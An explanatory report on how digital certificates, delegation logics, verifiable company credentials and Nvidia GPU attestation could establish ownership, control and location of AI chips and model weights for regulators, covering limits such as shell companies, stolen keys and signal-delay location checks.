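# Cryptographic certificates for ownership and signing authority over AI compute and model weights

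## Keys, certificates and the question of who controls AI systems

A digital certificate is a signed statement that binds a cryptographic key to a name, a right or a device. Web browsers check certificates whenever they open a secure page, to confirm that the server belongs to the site in the address bar. Certificates could in principle also cover two assets that every developer of advanced AI needs: accelerators and model weights. Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers store them as files, and the weights and code together make up the model.

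If a chain of certificates linked a chip or a weights file to a named company, a regulator or a customer could verify the link cryptographically instead of relying on the company's claim. They would still have to trust whoever issued the certificates.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Finding a file that matches a given hash by brute force would take about 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files that match each other would take about 2^128. A 32-byte hash therefore identifies the exact file of a model with 70 billion weights, which fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

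Hash functions can fail with age. In 2017 cryptographers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate issuers and browser makers agree on for secure websites, did not end the last permitted uses of SHA-1 in certificates until 15 September 2026.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing takes the private key *sk* and the hash *H(m)* of a message *m* and produces a signature:

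σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

Anyone with the public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, σ), which returns "accept" or "reject".

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the working in miniature. The signer picks two primes, here 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get 3233. The public key is 3233 together with the exponent 17. From the primes the signer also calculates a private exponent, 2753, which reverses the effect of the public one because 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 60 × 52. To sign a message whose hash is 2790, the signer raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 65. That is the signature. A verifier raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233, gets the remainder 2790 and compares it with the hash of the message that arrived. A forger could recover the private exponent by splitting 3233 into its primes. That is trivial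 here, and beyond any present computer for the numbers of 600 digits and more in real use. (Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.)

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that person is. Certificates exist to identify the key's holder.

### What a certificate contains

Nearly all certificates on the Internet follow a format called X.509, which dates from 1988. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, set out the form that the Internet uses. A certificate in this form contains:

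- a serial number, unique among the certificates of that issuer
- the name of the issuer
- the name of the subject, which may be a person, an organisation or a device
- the subject's public key
- a start date and an end date
- extensions, which among other things list the permitted uses of the key

The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), a body that uses its key to sign certificates for others. It signs all these fields together, so nobody can alter the name or the dates without invalidating the signature. People can therefore send certificates over untrusted networks and keep them in unprotected storage.

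The reliability of the binding between key and name depends on what the CA did before signing. A careful CA sends the applicant a random challenge to sign, which shows that the applicant has the private key. But Cooper and colleagues also allow a CA to rely only on the applicant's assertion, and they advise anyone who uses a certificate to review the CA's published policy first.

Any organisation can define its own extensions to the certificate format, so a community that wanted certificates to record a new kind of fact, such as a right to a chip, would not need a new format. An issuer may mark an extension as critical, and software that cannot process a critical extension must reject the certificate.

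### Checking a chain of three

Software that checks certificates starts with a small number of public keys, called trust anchors or root keys, which it accepts without further proof. Every chain it checks must start with one of these keys. A root key signs certificates for intermediate CAs and seldom for ordinary customers. The intermediate CAs sign certificates for end keys, which are used for everyday work.

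Suppose a company called Example Lab publishes a weights file with a signature. A hospital downloads the file, the signature, the certificate for Example Lab's key and the certificate for the intermediate CA. The hospital is the relying party, meaning the party that checks a certificate or signature and acts on the result. Its software already holds the root key and proceeds as follows.

1. It uses the root key to verify the signature on the intermediate's certificate. It also confirms that the issuer's name on that certificate is the root's name, that today falls between the start and end dates, and that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it before its expiry date.
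2. It checks that the intermediate may issue certificates at all. The certificate must carry a flag that marks its subject as a CA, and the permitted uses of its key must include the signing of certificates. A length limit may cap the number of further intermediates, and a name limit may confine the intermediate to certain names, for instance those within one organisation.
3. It takes the public key out of the intermediate's certificate and repeats the checks of step 1 on Example Lab's certificate with that key. It also confirms that Example Lab's name falls within any name limit and that the permitted uses of the key cover the signing of files.
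4. It computes the hash of the weights file and verifies the file's signature with Example Lab's public key.

If any step fails, the software should reject the file. Without the CA flag in step 2, Example Lab could use its own end key to sign a certificate in a competitor's name, and every signature in the longer chain would verify. Cooper and colleagues therefore forbid software to verify a certificate with a key whose own certificate lacks the flag.

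Revocation is the check that most depends on fresh information. A CA revokes a certificate when, for example, the subject changes its name, an employee leaves the organisation, or someone may have stolen the private key. Cooper and colleagues describe a method in which the CA regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and the verifier looks for the certificate's number on a recent list. If the CA publishes weekly, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to a week after someone discovers the theft. Verifiers can instead ask an online service about a single certificate, which cuts the delay, but then they have to trust the service.

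Short certificate lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key, because the key becomes useless once its certificate expires. The CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate to 200 days in March 2026 and has scheduled cuts to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

### Why root keys stay offline

Root certificates last far longer, about 8 to 25 years under the same CA/Browser Forum rules, because replacing a root key means changing the software of everyone who relies on it. Theft of a root key is also the worst thing that can happen to a hierarchy, because the thief can create new intermediates at will and no higher key exists to revoke the root. If an intermediate's key is stolen instead, the thief can issue false certificates only until the root revokes that intermediate.

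CAs guard against this with hardware security modules, which are dedicated devices that generate private keys internally and sign data on request without ever releasing the keys in readable form. Many of these devices erase their keys if someone opens the casing. An intruder who takes over the computer attached to a module can request signatures while the intrusion lasts, but cannot extract the key.

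That protection is not enough for a root key, since a single false signature may create a false intermediate. CAs therefore also disconnect the root's equipment from the network. The CA/Browser Forum's *Network Security Controls v1.4* required CAs to keep root systems offline or "air-gapped", and a later version, in force since July 2025, defines an air-gapped system as one that is physically and logically separate from all others. Keeping a root offline is practical because it signs only a few intermediate certificates and revocation lists a year, which staff can carry in and out by hand while the intermediates handle the daily traffic. Insiders remain a danger, so CAs usually require two or more people to take part in any use of a root key.

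### Chips and weights as things to certify

Chips are relatively easy to count. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, put the number of factories able to make advanced AI chips at fewer than two dozen worldwide, and the price of a chip at $10,000 to $40,000. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware as "physical and excludable", meaning that only one party can hold a chip at a time. It contrasts hardware with data and algorithms, which people can copy and send around the world. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a scheme that covered only these would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

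Model weights, by contrast, can be copied exactly at almost no cost, and copying leaves the original in place.

This difference determines what a certificate can do for each. A manufacturer can seal a private key, called the device key, inside a chip and issue a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier then sends the chip a random number to sign. If the signature is correct and nobody has extracted the key, it must have come from that chip.

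Nothing comparable is possible for a weights file, which is only data, so a copy contains everything the original does. A developer can sign the file to show where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature also verifies on a stolen copy, and it doesn't show how many copies exist or who has them. It covers only the exact file. Training the model even a little further changes the hash, and the signature no longer verifies.

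### Why governments and others want to know

The most immediate reason to verify who has AI chips is export control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under such controls. If owners could cheaply show that they still had their chips, it would be easier to tell lawful buyers from smugglers. Another reason is accountability for large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The article in Asterisk proposed requiring anyone with a large number of chips to register training runs in advance, which a regulator could enforce only if it knew who had the chips. States might also one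 day agree to limit some uses of AI and declare their stocks of chips to one another, and inspectors would then need something to check the declarations against.

The first reason to sign model weights is to guard against tampering. An attacker who alters a model between its developer and its user can plant behaviour that the developer's tests never saw. Users can detect from a signature any change made after signing, but not changes made before. A signature also shows which organisation vouches for a model, so a developer can identify the model by its hash in a report on the training run, and a regulator can later confirm that the model in service is the one in the report. States could use hashes in the same way under an agreement with each other. A government could declare a model's hash without revealing the weights, and inspectors it later admitted could check that the model they were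 shown was the declared one.

Some of this machinery already exists. Website certificates have worked on a vast scale for decades. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, puts device keys in its recent data-centre GPUs and issues certificates for them, and some model publishers sign their weights files. Software makers have signed their programs for much longer. Since June 2023, CAs must ensure that a customer's code-signing key stays in a hardware module, according to *Similarity between CS input and CS output (98.809%)*, a marked-up text of the industry's rules.

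Certificates of chip ownership are only a proposal, and no public system certifies who owns AI compute. Asterisk described a registry of chips and their owners that would be updated at every sale, but no public version has been built. O'Gara and colleagues treat chips that report their location, or that do not work without a licence, as subjects for further research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems, and calls many of the tools it discusses "hypothetical and speculative".

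## Owning, possessing, controlling and signing for an asset

Several parties can truthfully claim to have the same AI chip. A finance company may own it, a data-centre firm may keep it in its building, an AI developer may run programs on it, and each employs people who sign documents about it. A registry that did not distinguish these relations would mislead its users even if every entry were correct.

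### Four relations

Legal ownership is the right, under the law that governs an asset, to use it, sell it and exclude others from it, apart from any rights the owner has given away. Physical possession means having custody of the asset, and so being able to unplug it, open it or carry it off. Operational control is the ability to run jobs on a chip or change its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware. Signing authority is the right, within an organisation or a legal order, to sign in its name.

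Ownership and signing authority are rights that exist because a legal system recognises them. Possession and operational control are facts about what someone can do. Having a private key likewise makes someone able to sign, but doesn't give them the right to. A signature check can show that somebody was able to use a key, but conclusions about rights need further evidence.

Model weights fit the same scheme, except that any number of people can possess the same weights at once. Ownership therefore consists of legal rights to stop others from copying or using them, under contracts, trade-secret law and perhaps copyright. A thief with a copy has full operational control of that copy but no right to it.

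In large organisations, software that logs in under its own credentials has much of the operational control. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that such machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Because a script can have its own credentials, it can keep its access after the employee who set it up leaves.

The table shows where the four relations usually lie in seven awkward cases, though contracts and national laws differ.

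| Case | Legal owner | Physical possession | Operational control | Signing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased cluster | Leasing company | Data-centre firm | Lessee | Lessor's officers for a sale, lessee's officers for use |
| Cloud tenant | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Tenant for jobs, provider for firmware and power | Each party for its own share |
| Shell company | The shell | Often a hosting firm | Whoever directs the shell | The shell's registered director |
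| Data centre seized by a state | Disputed | The state | The state, if it can log in or reset the machines | Depends on whose law applies |
| Merger | Merged company | Same site as before | Same staff as before | Officers of the merged company |
| Dismissed employee with a key | Employer | Employer | Employer, and the ex-employee while the key still works | Current officers only |
| Lender with a claim on the chips | Borrower, until default | Borrower | Borrower | Borrower's officers, often with the lender's consent for a sale |

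A register of owners would list a leased cluster under a finance company that may never have run a program on it. It would omit a developer that trains a model on rented cloud capacity, even though a regulator of training runs most wants to find that developer.

A shell company has no business of its own and exists to hold assets for someone else. Every record about it may be correct, since the shell does own the chips and its director is authorized to sign for it, but the records omit the person who tells the director what to sign.

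When a state seizes a company's data centre, the device keys stay inside the chips and go on producing signatures for the new possessor. The company's officers still have its signing key and can sign a statement that the company owns the chips, although they can no longer switch one off. All these signatures verify, but whether the state has become the owner may depend on which country's courts decide.

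A merger transfers ownership on a date set by law, but the machines and staff stay where they were. Certificates in the old company's name may then refer to a company that no longer exists. A dismissed employee may no longer sign for the company but is still able to, and a relying party cannot tell that the signature is unauthorized until the employer has the certificate revoked. In common-law countries, the signature may still bind the company if it let outsiders believe that the employee was still in post.

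A lender with a claim on the chips has the right to take and sell them if the borrower defaults. A certificate with a single field for the owner has no place to record that claim. In many countries, a buyer could check the certificate, pay for the chips and still lose them to the lender.

### From a valid signature to the owner's consent

Suppose a data-centre firm receives a message in the name of a fictional company, Northern Compute, which permits Example Lab to use 4,000 of its chips until 31 December. The signature on the message verifies. To conclude that the owner of the chips authorised this, the firm needs five premises:

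1. The signature scheme is sound, so nobody could have made the signature without the private key.
2. Only the intended holder can use that private key.
3. The CA bound the key to the right party, in this case Northern Compute.
4. The person who signed had authority inside Northern Compute to sign this message.
5. Northern Compute owns the chips.

Mathematics and decades of failed attacks support the claim that the signature scheme is sound. Hardware security modules only partly support the claim that the key's holder alone can use it, because a module will also sign for a colleague who knows the access code.

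Cryptography can show that the CA signed the certificate, but not that the applicant was Northern Compute. Confirming the applicant's identity depends on the CA's staff, the company register they consulted and the honesty of the officials who keep it. The signer's authority depends on the company's articles, board resolutions and company law, and ownership depends on invoices, contracts and sometimes a court judgment. A registrar could sign a statement that Northern Compute owns the chips, but the firm would then need similar premises about the registrar: that nobody else can use the registrar's key, that the official had authority to sign, and that the register is right.

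A better signature scheme can add little assurance. If the five premises fail with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance that all of them hold is at least 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *p*₅) and at most 1 minus the largest of the five. With invented values of practically zero for the scheme, 1% each for the key and the CA, 3% for the signer's authority and 5% for ownership, the conclusion holds with a probability between 90% and 95%, and a longer key changes neither bound. Real fraud is worse than this suggests, because a fraudster picks the premise that is easiest to break. Bribing a registry clerk or forging an invoice is far easier than breaking a modern signature scheme.

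The premises must also hold at the time of signing, but a signature alone does not prove when someone made it. A dismissed employee can backdate a message unless an independent service must timestamp it.

In the hard cases, different premises fail. The dismissed employee lacks authority. A merger leaves the CA's binding out of date, and a seizure or a lender's claim may change the owner. With a shell company, all five premises can be true even though the relying party doesn't know who owns or controls it.

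### Certificates for names and certificates for permissions

An ordinary certificate binds a key to a name. In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) argued that a verifier rarely needs the name. They credit the idea of the certificate to Loren Kohnfelder's 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT. At that time, people mostly dealt with others they had met, so a name reminded them of what they knew about the person. A computer that receives a request from a stranger has no such knowledge. It must decide whether the key's holder is allowed to do something, and the holder's name is almost never enough to decide that.

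Ellison and colleagues therefore distinguish certificates by what they bind together:

- An identity certificate binds a name to a key.
- An attribute certificate binds an authorisation to a name.
- An authorisation certificate binds an authorisation directly to a key.

Suppose a cluster should accept jobs from Example Lab. If its software identifies users by name, it needs an attribute certificate that permits Example Lab to run jobs and an identity certificate that links a key to Example Lab. These usually come from two issuers, and an attacker who corrupts either one can gain access. A false attribute certificate gives the permission to the attacker's own name, and a false identity certificate links Example Lab's name to the attacker's key. An authorisation certificate removes one of these routes because it permits the holder of a particular key to run jobs, without relying on a name.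 Investigators can still look up who holds the key after abuse. An error in that record may lead them to the wrong party, but it doesn't give anyone access to the cluster.

Ellison and colleagues place the source of the permission in an access control list, which is kept with the resource and sets out which keys may do what. Certificates only pass on power that the list has granted. The scheme treats the resource's owner as the author of the list, but on a real cluster, whoever has operational control can edit it, whether or not they own anything. A cluster can therefore use authorisation certificates without anyone establishing who owns it. This is convenient for engineers but doesn't help a regulator who wants to know the owner.

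The same working group argued over whether the holder of a permission should be able to pass it on. In one of its examples, the US Commerce Department might let software manufacturers declare a cryptographic product exportable but not want them to hand that power to others. Some members thought such a ban pointless, because a keyholder can lend out the key or run a service that signs on request for somebody else. The group settled on a yes-or-no setting in each certificate that controls whether the permission can be passed on. It assumed that most people value their keys too much to lend them, or that the keys will be locked in hardware. That assumption looks weaker for compute, because a tenant with no right to pass on its permission can still run a stranger's job under its own key, and the cluster will receive only valid requests.

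A statement such as "Northern Compute owns chip 4711" attaches a fact to a name, so it belongs in an attribute certificate. An X.509 certificate could carry the fact in an extension instead, but Ellison and colleagues point out that a single issuer must then be an authority on both the name and the extra fact. CAs have long experience in checking company names but almost none in checking sale contracts for chips. The extension would also shorten the certificate's useful life, since the certificate would lapse whenever the name or the ownership changed. The Internet's standards body published the SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) work as an experimental protocol, and X.509 identity certificates remain the usual kind.

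### Acting for an owner: the "speaks for" relation

Owners of large clusters often leave the running of them to an operator. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, supplied a logic for such arrangements while working at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Their basic notion is the principal, which is anything that can count as the source of a statement: a person, a machine, a role such as "manager", a group or a cryptographic key. They write *A* ⇒ *B*, read "*A* speaks for *B*", when a statement by *A* entitles us to proceed as though *B* had made it:

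if *A* ⇒ *B* and *A* says *s*, then *B* says *s*

The "speaks for" relation is transitive, so if a key speaks for an officer and the officer speaks for a company, the key speaks for the company.

New links come from what Lampson and colleagues call handoff. If *A* says that *B* speaks for *A*, then *B* does speak for *A*. Anyone who already speaks for *A* can make the same grant on *A*'s behalf, which is how a CA works. Trusting a CA to say which key belongs to Northern Compute also lets the CA speak for Northern Compute, because it could certify one of its own keys under that name.

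Lampson and colleagues concede that unrestricted handoff is too powerful when *A* is a group, since any member could then bring in an outsider. Companies have the same problem, because a cluster operator who fully spoke for the owner could sell the chips. The logic therefore includes a qualified version of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file. A principal can also act in a role, written "*A* as *R*", which carries less authority than *A*.

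Delegation best describes the operator's role. Let *O* be the owner and *P* the operator. *P*|*O*, read "*P* quoting *O*", stands for *P*'s claims about what *O* says, which may be false. "*P* for *O*" means that *P* is acting on *O*'s behalf.

1. The owner offers it: *O* says (*P*|*O* ⇒ *P* for *O*).
2. The operator accepts it: *P*|*O* says (*P*|*O* ⇒ *P* for *O*).
3. An axiom of the theory lets *O* and *P*|*O* together speak for "*P* for *O*". Both have now made the same statement, so by handoff it holds: *P*|*O* ⇒ *P* for *O*.

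From then on, a command that the operator sends in the owner's name is treated as coming from "*P* for *O*". Neither side can create this principal alone, so the owner cannot make the operator responsible without its consent, and the operator cannot claim authority that the owner never gave. The cluster's access list might allow "*P* for *O*" to schedule jobs and install approved firmware, but allow only *O* to release chips for removal. A log of the commands would also show when the operator was acting for the owner.

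Lampson and colleagues end a delegation by letting it expire. They suggest a lifetime of about 30 minutes, after which the operator must ask for a renewal. An owner who keeps the main signing key offline cannot renew every half hour, but the theory also lets the offline key sign a year-long mandate that is valid only with a fresh countersignature from an online service. The service cannot grant authority by itself, so an attacker who takes it over can at worst delay the owner's withdrawal of a mandate. A chain of such statements expires as soon as any statement in it does.

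The logic cannot enforce terms that the machine cannot check. If the contract forbids the operator to train models for certain customers, the cluster will still accept such a job from "*P* for *O*", and the log will not show whether the owner knew. Lampson and colleagues also assume that each machine's hardware and local operating system are trustworthy. An operator with physical possession and control of the firmware may be able to replace the program that reads the access list, and the limits in the owner's delegation would then have no effect.

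### Officers' roles and the verifiable LEI

For most of the history of certificates, the premise that the signer had authority inside the company has had the least technical support. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) now partly addresses this with the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI). The vLEI adds signed credentials to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that GLEIF oversees for companies and other organisations that take part in financial transactions. More than 3.1 million LEIs were active on 30 June 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026). GLEIF qualifies issuers, an issuer gives a credential to a company, and further credentials tie named people to roles in that company. These roles may be official, such as director, or functional roles that the company defines.

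GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) lays down how an officer obtains a credential.

1. The company's authorised representatives confirm who the officer is and meet the officer live, for example on a video call without filters or avatars. During the meeting the officer signs a fresh challenge. The representatives then sign an authorisation, in whatever number the company's own threshold demands.
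2. The issuer checks that the company's LEI is active and looks for the officer's name and role in an official source such as a business registry. If no public source has them, the issuer may accept notarised articles, board minutes or a certificate of incumbency. It may not rely on the company's website or on uncertified papers.
3. A member of the issuer's staff holds another live meeting, repeats the challenge and signs the credential. A second member of staff must approve and sign it too.
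4. The officer accepts the credential, and GLEIF adds it to the company's public LEI page.

If the issuer cannot confirm the role, it must refuse the official credential, and the company may ask for a functional one instead. A relying party therefore learns much more from an official role than from a functional one.

These rules give substantial support to both the CA's binding of key to company and the signer's authority. However, the credential holds the LEI, the person's legal name and the role, but doesn't list the person's powers. Someone can verify that a signature came from Northern Compute's finance director without knowing whether the director may pledge 4,000 chips to a bank. The company can chain a further credential with such details to the first, but the framework does not require one. The framework does make the company liable for its officials' misuse of these credentials,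 which gives a relying party some legal reassurance when the credential doesn't prove the signer's authority.

A dismissed employee can still hold a valid credential if the company has not started to revoke it. The company must start revocation when a credential holder changes roles or leaves, and the issuer must then act within an agreed time. If GLEIF withdraws an issuer's own credential, verifiers must reject all role credentials from that issuer after a 90-day grace period.

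Shell companies can pass these checks without cheating. In a company with one employee, GLEIF allows the same person to authorise and receive the credential. The LEI record may help an investigator further, because it has fields for a direct and an ultimate parent. GLEIF reports that 99% of registrants gave information on parents in the second quarter of 2026, and that issuers had checked every element of 87.9% of records against public sources. But a parent here means another legal entity that consolidates the company's accounts, so a shell owned by a private individual can truthfully report that it has none. GLEIF also warns that a valid credential does not show that a company is honest or complies with the law.

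There is little public evidence that the vLEI is in use. It is a working system with several qualified issuers, and GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* gives 12 October 2026 as the date TrustAsia, a certificate authority in Shanghai, joined them. Much of the reported activity is trials and plans. GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements tested a prototype that linked open-finance networks in Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Hong Kong and India, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. The rules for an American healthcare scheme are still being written, according to Biometric Update's *DirectTrust, GLEIF partner to advance verifiable organizational identity in healthcare*, and TrustAsia intends to explore vLEIs for signed PDF documents. GLEIF has also proposed chains of vLEI credentials that would show which organisation authorised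 an AI agent and within what limits, similar to the delegation that Lampson and colleagues described.

No public scheme applies vLEIs to the ownership of AI chips, though nothing in the design rules it out. A chip registry could identify owners by LEI and accept declarations only from officers with a valid role credential. The credential would show which company made a declaration and which officer signed it, but the registry would still need invoices, inspections or a court to establish that the company owned the chips.

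## How an AI chip proves which chip it is

A registry entry for chip 4711 is useful only if an inspector can tell which piece of hardware chip 4711 is. Looking at the equipment may not be enough. In a complaint filed in March 2026, US prosecutors described a scheme that shipped servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia and used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). (These are allegations, not findings of guilt.)

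### Serial numbers and device keys

A serial number can't prove a chip's identity, because anyone who has seen the number can print it on another chip's casing or program a server to report it.

A device key is much harder to imitate, because the chip proves that it has the key without revealing it. It does this by signing a random number, called a challenge, that the verifier sends. Recording earlier answers doesn't help a forger, because a 32-byte challenge has 2^256 possible values and the same one will practically never come up again.

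A correct answer shows that the chip took part in the exchange, but not that it is in the server in front of the inspector. A replica could forward the challenge over the network to the real chip elsewhere and pass back the answer. An inspector on site can prevent this by first disconnecting the server from all outside networks. A remote verifier has to judge from how long the reply takes.

### Attestation of an Nvidia GPU, step by step

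Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or state. Nvidia introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It was meant for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the operator of the machine that processes it. Before sending any data, the customer wants to know that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

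Nvidia has published only an outline of the hardware involved. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out some of the missing details for the H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The following sequence comes from their work and Nvidia's own documents.

1. During production, the manufacturer burns a Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite later. Each chip has a different key. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it.
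2. Nvidia's certificate hierarchy vouches for the chip. For a switch tray, a piece of networking equipment, Nvidia describes a root key that certifies an intermediate CA for the product, which certifies CAs for the manufacturing facilities, which in turn certify the devices. A GPU's chain must also end at Nvidia's own root.
3. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. It also records measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and of certain settings.
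4. The verifier sends a random challenge. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the challenge and the measurements, and the verifier also collects the certificates.
5. The verifier checks the certificate chain, the signature on the report and the challenge. It also confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
6. It asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. This query carries a random number of its own, so nobody can answer it with an old reply from before the revocation.
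7. It compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files for each version of its firmware and driver. The public service that distributes these files also covers network cards and switches, according to IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*.

The result is a pass or fail, with details such as the chip's model, its unique identifier and whether debugging is switched on.

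Despite the term "driver measurement," a pass does not show that the driver, the program the host computer uses to operate the GPU, is unmodified. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that attestation still passed with a modified driver loaded. Another participant replied that the GPU signs measurements of its own fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but does not check the driver itself. To detect a modified driver, the verifier needs a separate attestation from the computer's main processor.

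### Dependence on the manufacturer

Nvidia certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. It also offers to check GPUs itself through its Remote Attestation Service. Intel's competing service, Trust Authority, can check both Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. It can pass the GPU's evidence to Nvidia or check it with a local component, but that component still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. A government that distrusted Nvidia would therefore gain little by running its own verifier.

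Open hardware designs would reduce some of this dependence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source designs for the root of trust, the part of a chip that all later checks rely on. Other researchers have recommended them for chips that would enforce rules on AI computation. Anyone can search an open design for flaws, whereas Gu and colleagues found conflicting public accounts of which processor in Nvidia's GPUs performs attestation. But a factory must still give each chip its secret, someone must still certify it, and an open design cannot show that the factory kept no copies of the secret.

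### What the report leaves out

The current version of *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's specification of attestation results, lists 31 items for each GPU, all concerning the hardware, its firmware or the verifier's checks. A regulator who started from such a report would still have to get most of the answers elsewhere.

| Question | Evidence in the report | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Certificate chain and signature | None, if the verifier trusts Nvidia |
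| Which GPU is it? | Unique identifier | None |
| Is its firmware approved? | Measurements | Nvidia's reference values |
| Who bought it? | None | The seller's records |
| Who owns it now? | None | Contracts, a registry or a court |
| Which tenant is using it? | None | The cloud provider's customer records |
| What is the job for? | None | Records of the job, or inspection |
| Where is it? | None | A visit or a delay check |

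The unique identifier links the chip's report to the other records. If Nvidia keeps the identifiers of the chips it ships, it can look up the first customer for any chip that answers a challenge. But the report will look the same if that customer has since sold or leased the chip, or if someone has stolen it.

The chip also holds some evidence about jobs that is not in the report. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power use. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they are weak evidence when an operator wants to cheat. An outside observer can also infer the type of job from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators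 who disguise their jobs. Even if they were perfectly accurate, these classifiers would detect training but not what the model was for.

### From attested chips to a cluster

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over fast links, so a regulator of training runs needs to know how chips are clustered. Ten thousand valid attestations don't show whether the chips form one cluster or are spread across twenty unconnected data centres. They also don't show whether the operator has ten thousand more chips.

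Nvidia's existing products supply some of the evidence about connections. A GPU's attestation result can optionally include identifiers for its physical links to NVSwitches, the switches that join GPUs into larger units. Nvidia also provides attestation for its newest NVLink switch chip and for several lines of network cards. A verifier could in principle collect reports from all these parts, match the two ends of each link and map the cluster. The switches would have to report which GPUs are attached to them, because otherwise the map would rest only on the reports the operator chose to submit. Nvidia built these features for customers who want to secure their own machines, and mapping a cluster for a regulator would be a new use.

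O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components. If each chip accepted and sent data only after authenticating the other chip, it would have reliable evidence of which chips it had exchanged data with. The same mechanism could cap the number of chips in a cluster and would protect model weights from anyone tapping the cables. They present it as a subject for research, and it would have to work with the many network layouts that developers use.

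Showing that the operator has left out no chips is harder, because a chip that nobody challenges produces no evidence. The verifier needs a chip count that does not come from the operator. Sales records can provide one for chips bought openly, but not for chips bought through an unknown intermediary.

A site's electricity use can give a rough upper limit on how many chips it is running. Suppose an operator declares 4,000 chips, each of which needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Together they should draw at most 6 megawatts. If the meter shows 9 megawatts, the extra 3 could supply another 2,000 chips. The extra power could also supply ordinary servers, and Ansari points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation.

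An inspector inside the building can instead pick installed chips at random, challenge them and look for their identifiers in the declaration. If 5% of the chips are undeclared, the chance that 60 random picks include none of them is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This works only for rooms that the inspector knows about and may enter. Picking chips from the operator's list would not work, because undeclared chips are not on it. Device keys do prevent an operator from counting one chip at two sites, because the same identifier would appear twice.

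### Checking location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the sender is near. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes how to use this for chips. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the time in between. If the round trip takes *T* seconds and the chip needs at least *s* seconds to sign, the distance *d* between them satisfies

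*d* ≤ *c* × (*T* − *s*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back.

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that should be in Malaysia. The answer arrives after 30 milliseconds, and the fastest possible signature takes 20. The signal therefore spent at most 10 milliseconds travelling to the chip and back, which puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in the Chinese province of Hainan, which is about 1,900 kilometres away. But if the verifier knew only that signing takes at least 15 milliseconds, the limit would rise to 2,250 kilometres and the chip could be in Hainan. Knowing the signing time precisely therefore matters as much as having a good network.

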